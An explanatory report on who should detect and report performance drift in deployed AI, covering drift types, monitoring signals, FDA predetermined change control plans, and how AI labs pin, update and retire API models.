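# Who should detect and report performance drift in deployed AI systems

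## What performance drift is and which duties are in dispute

Performance drift is a change, usually a decline, in how well an AI system does its task after an organisation has put it into use. In an invented example, a hospital buys a sepsis alert from a software vendor. The alert uses each patient's pulse, temperature and blood results to flag those at high risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within hours. In its first year, it flags 80 of every 100 patients who go on to develop sepsis. Two years later, this share, called the system's sensitivity, has fallen to 65 of every 100.

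The hospital may have opened a cancer ward. Chemotherapy weakens the immune response, so many of the new patients develop sepsis without the fever that marked it in the vendor's training data. The software has not changed, so this is a decline from a changed setting. Or the patients may be the same, but the vendor has shipped an update that lowers risk scores, and patients who used to cross the alert threshold no longer do. This is a decline from a changed system. In both cases the screen looks the same as before. A decline that produces no error message, and that the supplier has not announced, is a silent degradation.

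Much of the disagreement over who should monitor deployed AI starts from the fact that the hospital and the vendor have different information. The hospital knows about the cancer ward but may not know about the update, while the vendor knows only about the update.

Testing before release does not remove the problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on AI devices describes retrospective tests and static benchmarks as a baseline "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". *Validation is not enough* explains that even a test in a different hospital estimates performance only under conditions like those of the test, and that workflows, documentation and computer systems keep changing afterwards. Decline is not certain, though. A widely cited 2022 study by Vela and colleagues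 found degradation in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs, but *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading that figure as the share of medical tools that will get worse.

### Why systems decline

Statisticians describe changes in the setting in terms of the inputs X, here a patient's readings, and the outcome y, sepsis or no sepsis. The training data follow a joint distribution, P(X, y) = P(y | X) P(X). When new patients follow a different distribution, the model's accuracy may differ from what the vendor measured.

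In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(y | X) stays the same. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), which reports the consensus of a group convened by the UK medicines regulator, gives a hypothetical example. A program that detects early signs of Alzheimer's disease in speech is trained on native English speakers from a single region. When doctors use it nationwide, it wrongly flags healthy people as impaired because they have accents absent from its training data.

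The outcome can also become more or less common. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, call this label shift and give seasonal flu as an example. Suppose the sepsis alert flags 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 patients with 100 true cases, it raises 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so 47% of alerts are right. If only 50 of the 1,000 have sepsis, it raises 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so 30% are right. The alert would seem less reliable to nurses, even though its two error rates haven't changed.

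In concept drift, the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(y | X), changes. For example, if an expert committee lowers the blood-sugar threshold for diagnosing diabetes, some readings that used to count as healthy now count as diabetic. A model that learned the old threshold will misclassify patients with those readings, even though the readings themselves look ordinary.

Changes in equipment and record-keeping also cause drift, and often neither the vendor nor the hospital controls them. A scanner maker's software update can alter every image that an AI system receives, and one breast-screening system's recall rate tripled after such an update. The definitions behind some diagnoses changed when hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the international disease codes. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) notes that correcting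 a technical error of this kind can restore performance.

The remaining causes lie with the supplier. One is an update to the model itself. The vendor of the sepsis alert might retrain it on national data and improve the average result while making it worse for this hospital's older patients. Another is a change to the settings or serving software around the model. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists preprocessing code, data interfaces, thresholds, software dependencies and the deployment environment as things that can alter what the user sees. If a new release fills a missing blood result with zero where the old one carried forward the last reading, the same model will give different scores. The supplier of a general-purpose language model can likewise rewrite the standing instructions sent with every request. TRENDS Research's *The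 Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that organisations using such systems may not readily see the effects of updates, fine-tuning and configuration changes.

The statistical categories of drift group together changes made by different parties. Rotalinti and colleagues class both a manufacturer's change of alert threshold and a new diagnostic guideline from outside experts as concept drift. For assigning a duty, who made the change matters more than how it is classified. Several causes can also act at once, and Rotalinti and colleagues call it an open challenge to determine how much of a decline each one explains. The speed of the drift gives some indication of its cause. They suggest that abrupt drift, as after a new guideline or device, shows within days or weeks, while gradual drift may take five to ten years.

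### When acting on a prediction spoils the measurement

A sepsis alert is meant to help clinicians prevent what it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) discusses a model that forecasts dangerously low blood pressure in the next six hours. Clinicians see a high score and give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays stable. When predictions are later compared with outcomes, the model appears to have wrongly marked that patient as high risk. In a hypothetical group of 100 flagged patients, if 40 would have deteriorated without treatment and treatment prevents this in half of them, the records show 20 deteriorations, so a correct forecast of 40 looks twice as high as it should be.

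When staff treat patients because of a model's high scores, the model seems less accurate the better the treatment works. A hospital that switched off any tool whose measured accuracy fell could therefore switch off its best one. Recalibrating the model to the new records would also do harm by lowering the scores of patients who are safe only because somebody acted on the old scores.

The loop can also make a model's predictions come true. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital refuses an artificial-lung treatment to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. A stem-cell transplant patient with a predicted survival of 9% goes without the treatment and dies. Retraining on such cases lowers the prediction for the next patient to 0%. The model appears accurate, and comparing its predictions with outcomes will not reveal the problem.

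One remedy is to withhold the tool's output for randomly chosen patients and measure its accuracy only on them. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes this as a perpetual randomised trial and raises the ethical concern that once staff rely on a tool, patients without it may be at risk.

### What a monitor can watch

A monitor can watch the inputs, the outputs, or the results against ground truth (the confirmed correct answer for each case). Dolin and colleagues separate two statistical tests that people often confuse. The first checks whether the data before and after deployment come from the same distribution. The second checks whether performance M has fallen by more than a tolerated margin τ, or M(before) − M(after) > τ. The margin reflects what counts as a clinically meaningful drop. Only the second test measures performance drift. The table shows which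 signals each cause would typically move in the sepsis example.

| What happened | Inputs | Outputs | Results against ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of patients | Change | Usually change | Can fall |
| New relation between readings and disease | No change | No change | Fall |
| New equipment or record-keeping | Change | Usually change | Can fall |
| Vendor's new model, settings or serving software | No change | Usually change | Can rise or fall |
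| Staff act on the alert and prevent sepsis | Little change | Little change | Seem to fall, though the alert works |

Inputs are the easiest to monitor because the hospital doesn't have to wait for a diagnosis. But a hospital that monitors only inputs will miss every change the vendor makes and investigate shifts that do no harm. Rotalinti and colleagues note that after a covariate shift, a model may still rank patients correctly while the number who cross the treatment threshold changes considerably.

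Many software changes also affect outputs, such as the daily count of alerts. But outputs can also mislead, because a jump in alerts may be a correct response to a bad winter, and the count may hold steady even though the alerts now go to the wrong patients. The rate at which clinicians override alerts adds some information, but an override reflects a clinician's opinion, which may be wrong.

Ground truth is the only direct evidence, and the hardest to get. Confirmed diagnoses come late, cost money or never arrive, and Dolin and colleagues add that an average can hide a decline in one group of patients. Using a tool can also remove the source of its ground truth. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers letting AI report normal X-rays without a radiologist. This would end the usual audit of discrepancies, so the paper suggests that radiologists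 re-read a random sample instead. Language models pose a more basic problem. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) observe that without high-quality reference answers, evaluators often have no reliable way to decide whether an output is correct.

Good performance also doesn't prove that the data have stayed the same. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), which used the arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays, found that performance alone was a poor proxy for data drift and that detecting drift depended heavily on sample size.

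### One site or every site

The cancer ward affects one hospital. If the vendor has 200 customers and sensitivity there drops by 20 percentage points, the average across customers drops by a tenth of a point, which no one will notice. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed a legal and policy expert who expressed this worry by comparing a large academic centre, where people watch the models, with a community clinic in southern Idaho, where they do not: "It's gonna break in the second place and we're not gonna notice."

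A bad update, by contrast, can lower every hospital's results by a few points at once, and each hospital may blame its own patients or the season. Only someone who compares hospitals can see the common pattern. AMIA, the US medical informatics association, called for this kind of comparison in its *Washington Download* (2025), which recommends sharing data across institutions for aggregate reporting.

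Which sites see a decline is evidence about its cause, but not proof. A scanner maker's update affects every hospital that owns the scanner and no others. A vendor's update may harm just one site if that site has unusual patients or a custom configuration.

### Four duties and three parties

"Monitoring" often refers to four separate duties: detecting the decline, telling others about it, deciding whether to stop using the system, and repairing it. Rao and colleagues, who drew on three workshops with more than 250 participants, list "Who is responsible for monitoring?" and "Who is responsible for remediating incidents?" as separate open questions. One participant also asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

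In the sepsis case, the duties can fall to different parties. A nurse may be the first to notice missed patients. If the hospital tells only the vendor, the other 199 customers still don't know about the problem. The hospital can switch off its own alert immediately, at some risk to patients whose nurses have come to depend on it, but it can't switch off other customers' alerts. To fix the problem, the vendor may need to retrain the model, or the hospital may need to correct a faulty data feed.

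According to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the FDA's reporting tool has categories for malfunction, injury and death. A slow loss of sensitivity that nobody has yet traced to an injured patient fits none of them well. The association suggests adding fields for the algorithm's stability and for differences between its training data and current patients.

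Three parties could carry these duties. The developer builds and supplies the system, and is called the "manufacturer" in US device law and the "provider" in the EU's AI Act. The deployer, such as a hospital or a company that builds a product on an AI lab's model, uses the system in its own work. The regulator is the public authority with legal power over the product, such as the FDA. These roles can overlap. In an example from TRENDS Research, a hospital is the deployer, integrator and in some respects a supplier of a decision-support tool that runs on another company's general-purpose model, and each actor can say that another is responsible.

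Owens and colleagues asked 21 experts who should maintain and monitor medical AI, and many were unsure or named someone other than themselves. One machine-learning researcher doubted that it was a researcher's job and thought hospital IT teams were too overwhelmed to take it on. The interviewers call this a "responsibility vacuum". The sample is small and largely academic, so it cannot show how common the vacuum is.

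The FDA's request for comment drew more than 100 responses and turned the matter into an open dispute. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported that hospitals and surgeons said manufacturers should do the monitoring, while device companies opposed any new universal requirement. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that locked models, which do not change by themselves, may need no monitoring after sale. That argument addresses only half of the problem, because a locked model is as likely to fail in the cancer ward as any other model.

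Four positions have emerged.

- The developer should detect and report declines, because it knows the system, controls its updates and can compare customers. The American Hospital Association takes this side, and adds that some rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff for continuing measurement.
- The deployer should do it, because the setting changes on its premises and it holds the patients' outcomes. One of the experts whom Owens and colleagues interviewed pointed to US laboratory law, which makes each local laboratory validate and oversee even FDA-approved tests.
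- A regulator or independent body should do it, because developers and deployers may both prefer not to find a fault, and a public authority can compel disclosure. The FDA can already order a manufacturer to collect data on a marketed device, but Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) cites former commissioner Robert Califf's view that the agency cannot oversee AI after sale on its own.
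- The parties should divide the duty, each taking the part that its information and powers allow and passing on what it finds. The EU's AI Act places obligations on both providers and deployers, which leaves open whether the parts join up.

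## The case for the developer: predetermined change control plans

The first argument for making developers responsible for drift is that they know the system, control its updates and can compare customers. The vendor of the sepsis alert, for example, can test whether a decline came from an update or from a change at the hospital. Suppose sensitivity at one hospital has fallen from 80% to 65%, and the vendor released an update in the meantime. The vendor still has the old version and can run it on this month's patients. If it also finds only 65% of sepsis cases, the update isn't to blame and something at the hospital has changed. If it finds 80%, the update caused the decline. A hospital that has only the current version can't make this comparison, and a regulator would first have to get the old software from the vendor.

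The right repair depends on what caused the decline, but the vendor has to make most repairs to the model. It can restore the previous version for every customer or retrain the model for a new patient population. If another party were responsible for detecting a decline, someone would still have to tell the vendor before anyone could fix the model.

The vendor also earns money on every sale, which is a financial argument for making it pay for monitoring. If hospitals pay instead, the price of the alert leaves out part of the cost of using it safely, and the vendor's 200 customers each build much the same programme. The vendor could build one programme and spread its cost over all its licences, including those of small hospitals that could never afford their own. Paying for monitoring would also give the vendor a reason to design an alert that is cheap to monitor and keeps working well in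 new settings.

According to Rotalinti and colleagues, UK device law already requires the developer to provide evidence that a device performs as intended, under normal conditions of use, throughout its lifecycle.

The argument for the developer has two weak points. Hospitals hold the confirmed diagnoses, so the vendor can measure sensitivity only if hospitals share them, which contracts could require. A vendor that announces a decline may also lose customers, which gives it a reason not to look for one. Solving this probably takes a legal duty to look, with penalties for vendors that don't. In the United States, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is the legal instrument that comes closest to putting the developer's case into practice. The plan, which the FDA authorises together with the device, lists future changes the manufacturer may make without a new application.

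### Approving changes in advance

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. A manufacturer that wants to change a device significantly must generally apply again, through the route it first used to bring the device to market. The riskiest devices need premarket approval. Many others get 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. A third route, De Novo classification, is for new kinds of device with no predicate.

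This system can discourage manufacturers from fixing software that drifts. A manufacturer that notices a decline in performance may need another review before it can release a retrained model, but it can leave the declining model on the market without filing an application. Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the FDA reviews the planned change and the method of testing it before the manufacturer needs to make the change.

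The FDA first proposed predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in a 2019 discussion paper. According to *Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the proposal held developers accountable for their systems' real-world performance and had them update the FDA on changes in it. Congress wrote PCCPs into law in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section (U.S. Code, *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*), a manufacturer needs no new application for a change consistent with an authorised plan. The device must also be safe and effective without the change, so a manufacturer can't sell an inadequate device on the promise of later improvements.

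The law is weaker on performance after release than the 2019 proposal, because Congress let the FDA decide when to require notice of malfunctions. The agency "may require" a plan to include performance requirements for the changes, labelling for safe use, and "notification requirements if the device does not function as intended".

The FDA gives the details in its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it finalized in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three-part plan in the reissued version. The guidance isn't binding. The FDA uses "should" to mark a recommendation, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law.

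### The three parts of a plan

In the first part, the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists each change it intends to make. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. The manufacturer also specifies how often updates will come, whether software or people will implement them, and whether every customer will get the same one. A plan may allow local versions, such as a sepsis alert retrained for the hospital with the cancer ward. Local versions can correct a decline at one site, but they make it harder for the vendor to compare sites, which no longer run the same model.

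The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four components.

**Data management** covers how the manufacturer will collect new cases, establish the correct answer for each, and keep the test cases away from the people who develop the model. The FDA also wants to know how newer data will complement or replace older data, so that measured performance reflects current patients and care.

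**Retraining** covers which parts of the model may change and what triggers the change. The trigger can be a certain amount of new data, a date, or observed drift in the data, so a manufacturer can write a plan to retrain the model every January whether or not the hospitals' data have drifted.

**Performance evaluation** covers the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria, all fixed in advance. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one. The comparison with the original prevents small losses from adding up over successive updates. Suppose a plan let sensitivity fall by up to three percentage points against the latest version only. Five updates that each lost three points would all pass, and sensitivity would fall from 92% to 77%. If the same limit also applied against the original, the second update would fail. Similarly, Congress requires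 a company that uses a device with a PCCP as its predicate to compare its own product with the version the FDA authorised, not a version changed under the plan.

**Update procedures** cover how a new version reaches users and what they learn about it. The FDA recommends that the labelling mention the plan and, after an update, describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. An appendix lists questions for the manufacturer to consider:

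- Can users opt out of an update?
- Will the manufacturer rerun earlier patients' data on the new model, and tell users if the results differ in a way that matters clinically?
- How will it track wrong diagnoses that don't meet the criteria for an adverse event?
- How will it identify changes in performance within particular groups of patients?
- Does it have criteria or a plan for rolling devices back to a previous version?

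The third part of the plan, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias, and then the combined effect of all the changes. Changes that are harmless alone can still interact. For example, retraining for older patients might shift the risk scores, and a later change in how the software fills in missing blood results might shift them further in the same direction.

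Changes made under a plan must stay within the device's intended use and, in most cases, within its approved indications, meaning the conditions and patients it is for. The FDA illustrates these limits with hypothetical devices.

| Device | Allowed if the plan includes it | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms while sensitivity stays within a set margin | Claiming to predict instability before it starts |
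| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Running on more smartphones whose cameras meet a set specification | Using a heat-sensing camera, or giving the software to patients |
| Ventilator-settings software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition, site by site | The same retraining, judged against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and more types of X-ray machine | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

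A manufacturer that changes its plan will usually need a new authorisation. If it departs from the plan without one, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seek its seizure or a court injunction.

### A new scanner: one pass and one fail

The FDA's feeding-tube example uses letters in place of percentages. With invented numbers, it could work as follows.

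The software reads chest X-rays and moves those that probably show a misplaced feeding tube to the top of the radiologist's queue. It catches 92% of misplaced tubes on the X-ray machines for which the manufacturer validated it. Many customers are about to buy a new machine that produces images with different contrast. The plan allows retraining for new machines. To be accepted, the retrained model must have a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity on the new machine that lies entirely above 85%, and its results on the old machines must stay close to the original model's.

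The manufacturer collects images from the new machine at several hospitals and locks away a test set that includes 200 misplaced tubes. Radiologists determine the correct answers by the method in the plan. To pass, the model has to catch at least 180 of the 200 misplaced tubes.

In the first scenario, it catches 184, or 92%, with a confidence interval of about 87% to 95%. Results on the old machines hold steady. The manufacturer adds the new machine to the labelling, tells users about the update, records the change in its quality system and releases the new version without applying to the FDA again.

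In the second scenario, the model catches 176, or 88%. That is above the 85% threshold, but the interval runs from about 83% to 92%, so the true sensitivity could be below that and the model fails. Under the protocol the FDA recommends, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the update. The manufacturer may test again only if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, for example that one hospital exported its images in the wrong format. It can't lower the threshold to 80% or switch to a more lenient panel of radiologists without going back to the FDA.

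The limit on retesting matters because repeated attempts eventually produce a lucky pass. A model with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would pass this test about once in 40 tries. If the manufacturer tried ten such models, each on fresh cases, the chance of at least one passing would be about 22%. The FDA therefore asks, in its appendix, how a manufacturer will prevent bias if it plans to reuse test data.

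The failed test keeps a bad update out of hospitals, but it doesn't help a hospital that has already bought the new machine. The old software stays on the market, and it may miss more tubes on the new machine's images than it did on the old machine's. The guidance calls for the manufacturer to record the failure but doesn't recommend telling customers or the FDA about it.

### What a real update tested

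Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent update to the software, made under a PCCP. The first version used only the scan. The second version adds a model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it reverts to the first version when those details are missing.

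The team ran both versions on the 300 patients from the study that had supported the original authorisation, 83 of whom had the disease. The criteria included a sensitivity above 30%, a specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears) above 80%, and a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points. This margin meant that the confidence interval for the difference between the versions had to exclude a loss of 10 points or more.

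The new version found 37 of the 83 cases (44.6%) and the old one found 34 (41.0%). The interval for the difference ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so the update passed. Specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. Neither improvement was statistically significant, and the paper describes them as modest.

The margin is wide for a device that starts at 41%. A true loss of just under 10 points would mean missing nearly a quarter of the cases the first version finds, and the 30% floor would rule out only losses of more than about 11 points. IMVARIA tied the margin to the lower end of the first version's confidence interval. Because the original study was small, that interval was wide, which made the later test more lenient.

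The age of the data limits the test more than the margin does. The 300 cases came from registries and trials that enrolled patients between 2005 and 2018. Using the same patients for both versions was a good way to isolate the effect of the update, because nothing else differed. But data this old can't show how either version performs on patients scanned in 2026, with newer machines and after changes in treatment.

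The difference is easy to see in symbols. Let M(v, D) be the performance of version v on data D. The Fibresolve test compared two versions on one set of patients:

M(v1, D) − M(v2, D) < 10 points

A test for decline from a changed setting compares one version on patients from two periods, with τ again as the tolerated margin:

M(v1, D_then) − M(v1, D_now) > τ

Passing the first test is no evidence of passing the second. A PCCP test like Fibresolve's can catch a supplier's own harmful update before release, but it would miss the cancer ward case.

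A manufacturer that follows the FDA's advice to refresh its test data could also detect drift in the original version of its system. To judge an update, it would run the original version on data from recent patients and might notice that sensitivity had fallen from 92% to 84%. However, it would discover this only when it had an update to test, and the plan might not specify what to do next.

### Does a plan oblige the manufacturer to look for decline?

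A PCCP governs the changes a manufacturer chooses to make and does not in itself oblige the manufacturer to look for drift. The FDA's wording on monitoring is permissive. It recommends that manufacturers describe their post-market surveillance plans, which "may include real-world monitoring", and "anticipates" that they will monitor safety and effectiveness as they introduce changes. In the appendix, the FDA asks whether there is a risk-based plan to monitor real-world performance and, "if not, why is it not necessary?" A manufacturer can evidently answer no and give its reasons.

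The FDA says in a footnote that a manufacturer does not deviate from its plan by choosing not to make a change the plan allows. A vendor allowed to retrain its sepsis alert could therefore leave it unchanged for years while its sensitivity fell, without breaching the plan by failing to retrain.

The best counterargument is that a manufacturer can promise more in its plan than the guidance requires. Suppose the sepsis vendor commits to measuring sensitivity at 20 hospitals every quarter and rolling back any update that lowers it by more than five points. The FDA expects manufacturers to follow their authorised plans and treats failing to do so as a deviation, so a vendor that skipped the measurements would risk enforcement. The agency could also use its power under the 2022 law to require notices when a device doesn't work as intended. Whether a PCCP ensures that drift is detected therefore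 depends on what the manufacturer offers and what the FDA demands in each case.

Manufacturers also have duties outside the plan. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) notes that the 2023 draft of the guidance recommended "real-world monitoring", while the final version refers to post-market surveillance plans and procedures. She reads the new wording as a move towards more formal monitoring. The international quality standard ISO 13485 requires such surveillance, and the FDA built that standard into its own quality rules from February 2026. She says manufacturers must gather information from various sources, look for trends and use the results to manage risk and design updates.

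That duty applies with or without a PCCP, and it favours relying on developers. It is less certain to expose a silent degradation. A vendor could collect complaints and injury reports, find no trend and still not have measured the software's sensitivity. A nurse who never gets an alert for a septic patient may not know that the software should have raised one, so there may be no complaint to count.

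### Few devices have a plan, and the public sees little of it

Most AI devices have no PCCP. The latest count across all specialties is in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, by Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026). They identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for 43, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The first plan dates from the third quarter of 2023.

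The researchers call the low figure a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers have not been identified. When the final guidance came out, the law firm Ropes & Gray pointed to the work a plan takes before authorisation and to uncertainty about how many and what kinds of changes one plan may include. Some manufacturers may also have no changes planned, so a policy that relied on PCCPs to detect drift would miss their devices.

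Hospitals usually see only the public summary of a plan. Dabek and colleagues found that 90% of these summaries listed the planned changes, 83% described the protocol, 74% described how the manufacturer would notify users and 72% included an impact assessment. Among the devices with a notification plan, 70% used the labelling or instructions for use, 33% a notice in the software and 30% direct correspondence. A manufacturer that only edits the instructions has formally informed its customers, but the nurses using the device are unlikely to reread them.

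Summaries of radiology devices contain even less information about drift. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a 2026 review, examined 34 radiology AI devices with plans, including 22 that the FDA cleared in 2025. The reviewers scored each summary out of eight for completeness. The average was five, and scores ranged from zero to eight. The reviewers report that the summaries contained neither continuous performance monitoring nor predefined drift triggers for retraining. For nine devices, the FDA's public database and the device's summary conflicted on whether the device had a plan, and the reviewers had to settle the question by hand.

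The plans may include monitoring despite these gaps. The FDA lets manufacturers keep trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of public documents, so a full plan may contain thresholds that the summary omits. But a hospital deciding how much checking to do itself can't rely on a commitment that it can't read, because nobody will be monitoring the system if the hospital leaves that work to a vendor that isn't doing it.

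### Guidance that starts from performance

Drift is more prominent in British thinking on PCCPs. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, agreed joint principles with the FDA and Health Canada in 2023. The principles call for clearly defined and verifiable modifications, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, which also notes a comparable EU exception for changes that a provider defines in advance. The expert group that the MHRA later convened went further. Rotalinti and colleagues present PCCPs as one way to manage drift and want manufacturers to judge each case of drift by its speed, size, cause and impact.

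A plan like this might have the sepsis vendor roll back an update immediately if sensitivity dropped ten points in a week, but retrain at the next scheduled date if it slipped two points over three years. The vendor would have to measure performance regularly to know which response to choose. However, the group's recommendations aren't binding.

The US FDA has addressed monitoring more directly in a separate draft, which it announced in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The draft covers the whole life of an AI device, whether or not the manufacturer plans to change the device, so it could apply to devices without a PCCP. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, the draft discusses post-market plans for detecting data drift and responding to safety problems.

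The agency asked for comments on the draft's approach to monitoring, among other points. Cardiac Interventions Today's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance for Development of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) quotes the question, which included the use of a performance monitoring plan "as a means of risk mitigation". A manufacturer can offer monitoring for this purpose when a device carries a risk that testing before release can't settle. For example, a sepsis vendor whose trial included few cancer patients might promise to track sensitivity in that group. Such a commitment is narrower than a duty on every manufacturer to measure performance for as long as its device is in use.

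The guidance is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Being on that list doesn't guarantee that it will be finished on time. The law firm King & Spalding notes, in *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), that the draft was on the priority list for fiscal 2024, missed the deadline and moved to the next year's list. Even the final version would be guidance, so it could recommend that manufacturers look for declining performance but could not by itself require them to.

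## How AI labs tell customers that a model has changed

Before the FDA authorises an AI device, it reviews the first version and sometimes a plan for later ones. No regulator authorises each update to the general-purpose AI models that other companies build on. Suppose a firm sells clinics a tool that sorts patients' messages by urgency. The tool sends each message to an AI lab's model through a programming interface (API), and the model's answer determines whether a nurse reads the message within the hour or the next day. The FDA may regulate the tool, but the lab decides when to change the model, tests the change and chooses what to tell the firm.

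Every request to an API names a model. A firm that names a pinned version keeps getting the same model when newer ones come out. If it uses a floating alias instead, the lab can switch it to a newer model without the firm doing anything. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) offer both kinds of name. The table draws mainly on Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* and *Model deprecations*, and on OpenAI's and Google's developer documentation.

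| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions | Names with a date, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | Every full model ID, with or without a date | "Stable" names, which "usually don't change" |
| Floating aliases | `chat-latest`, which OpenAI updates regularly | Short names for models before the 4.6 generation | Names ending in `latest`; two weeks' notice by email before a switch |
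| Minimum notice before retirement | Six months; three for specialised variants; as little as two weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models | Two weeks for previews; for stable models, 0 to 29 days in the changelog in autumn 2026 |
| Requests after retirement | Fail | Fail | Often go to a newer model |
| Changelog | Dated entries on models, features and fixes | Release notes, and a history of retirements since 2024 | Dated entries on models, aliases and retirements |
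| Public status page | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What a pin fixes and what it leaves open

A pin fixes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anthropic promises not to update "the weights or configuration" of an existing model ID and releases each new version under a new ID. The names can still mislead. The short name `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias for the newest dated version of that model, whereas the similar-looking `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a pinned version. According to Anthropic, the alias `opus` in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, leads to Opus 5.5 on Google's cloud and to the older Opus 4.6 on Microsoft's.

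A model's answers depend on the system instructions sent with every request as well as on its weights. A firm using the API writes these instructions itself, so they stay the same until it edits them, but in the lab's own products the lab writes them and can change them at any time.

Newer models can also reason for more or less time before they answer. Gemini 4 Neon has four levels of effort and uses "high" unless the customer picks another. If a lab lowered its default from high to medium, a firm that had left the setting blank would find the model reasoning less about a confusing message from a patient, even though its weights hadn't changed. The firm can guard against this by stating the level in every request. Anthropic's promise about "configuration" may cover such defaults, but the company doesn't define the word.

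Anthropic lists three things that can change under a pinned name: the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. The router directs each request to a machine or a model. Safety classifiers screen requests for misuse, and a stricter one might start blocking messages from patients who have taken too many painkillers. Sampling logic picks each word from the options the model rates as likely. Anthropic describes the effects of such updates as occasional and minor, although its 2025 postmortem described larger ones. The company tells customers who notice unexpected differences under a pinned name that an infrastructure update is "the most likely cause". This helps customers who have already noticed a difference, but Anthropic does not promise in that guidance to announce these updates.

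Customers have lost the use of the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words and made changes easier to spot. At a low temperature, a firm could send the same message before and after a suspected change and expect nearly the same answer if the model hadn't changed. Anthropic removed the setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, Google deprecated it in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept custom values. Without the setting, a single different answer is weak evidence of a change, so the firm has to compare many answers.

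### How a pin ends

Labs retire pinned versions to free computing capacity for new models, and how much notice customers get depends on the lab. OpenAI promises six months for general models and gave exactly that for GPT-5, which it will shut down on 11 December 2026. It gave three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, announcing on 14 October that both would shut down on 14 January 2027. Its policy allows shorter notice when safety or compliance requires it, but OpenAI listed no reason alongside these dates. Some customers can keep a model longer by arranging dedicated capacity with OpenAI's sales team.

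Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before it retires a model, and every retirement date it has set since December 2025 fell 60 to 62 days after the announcement. Customers had about six months' notice for some older models. Anthropic emails customers who use a model through its own API but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves, because Amazon and Google set their own schedules for the Claude models they host.

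When an OpenAI or Anthropic model reaches its retirement date, requests to it fail. The triage tool stops, which is inconvenient, but the firm's engineers notice and find out why. Google's Gemini API often redirects the requests to a different model instead, so the tool keeps running.

On 8 October 2026, Google deprecated two stable models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and announced in the same changelog entry that requests to them now went to their successors. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been generally available for eight weeks. The changelog has no earlier warning for either model, though Google may have emailed customers. In July, Google's documentation had used Gemini 3.5 Flash as its example of a stable model, the type it recommended for most production apps.

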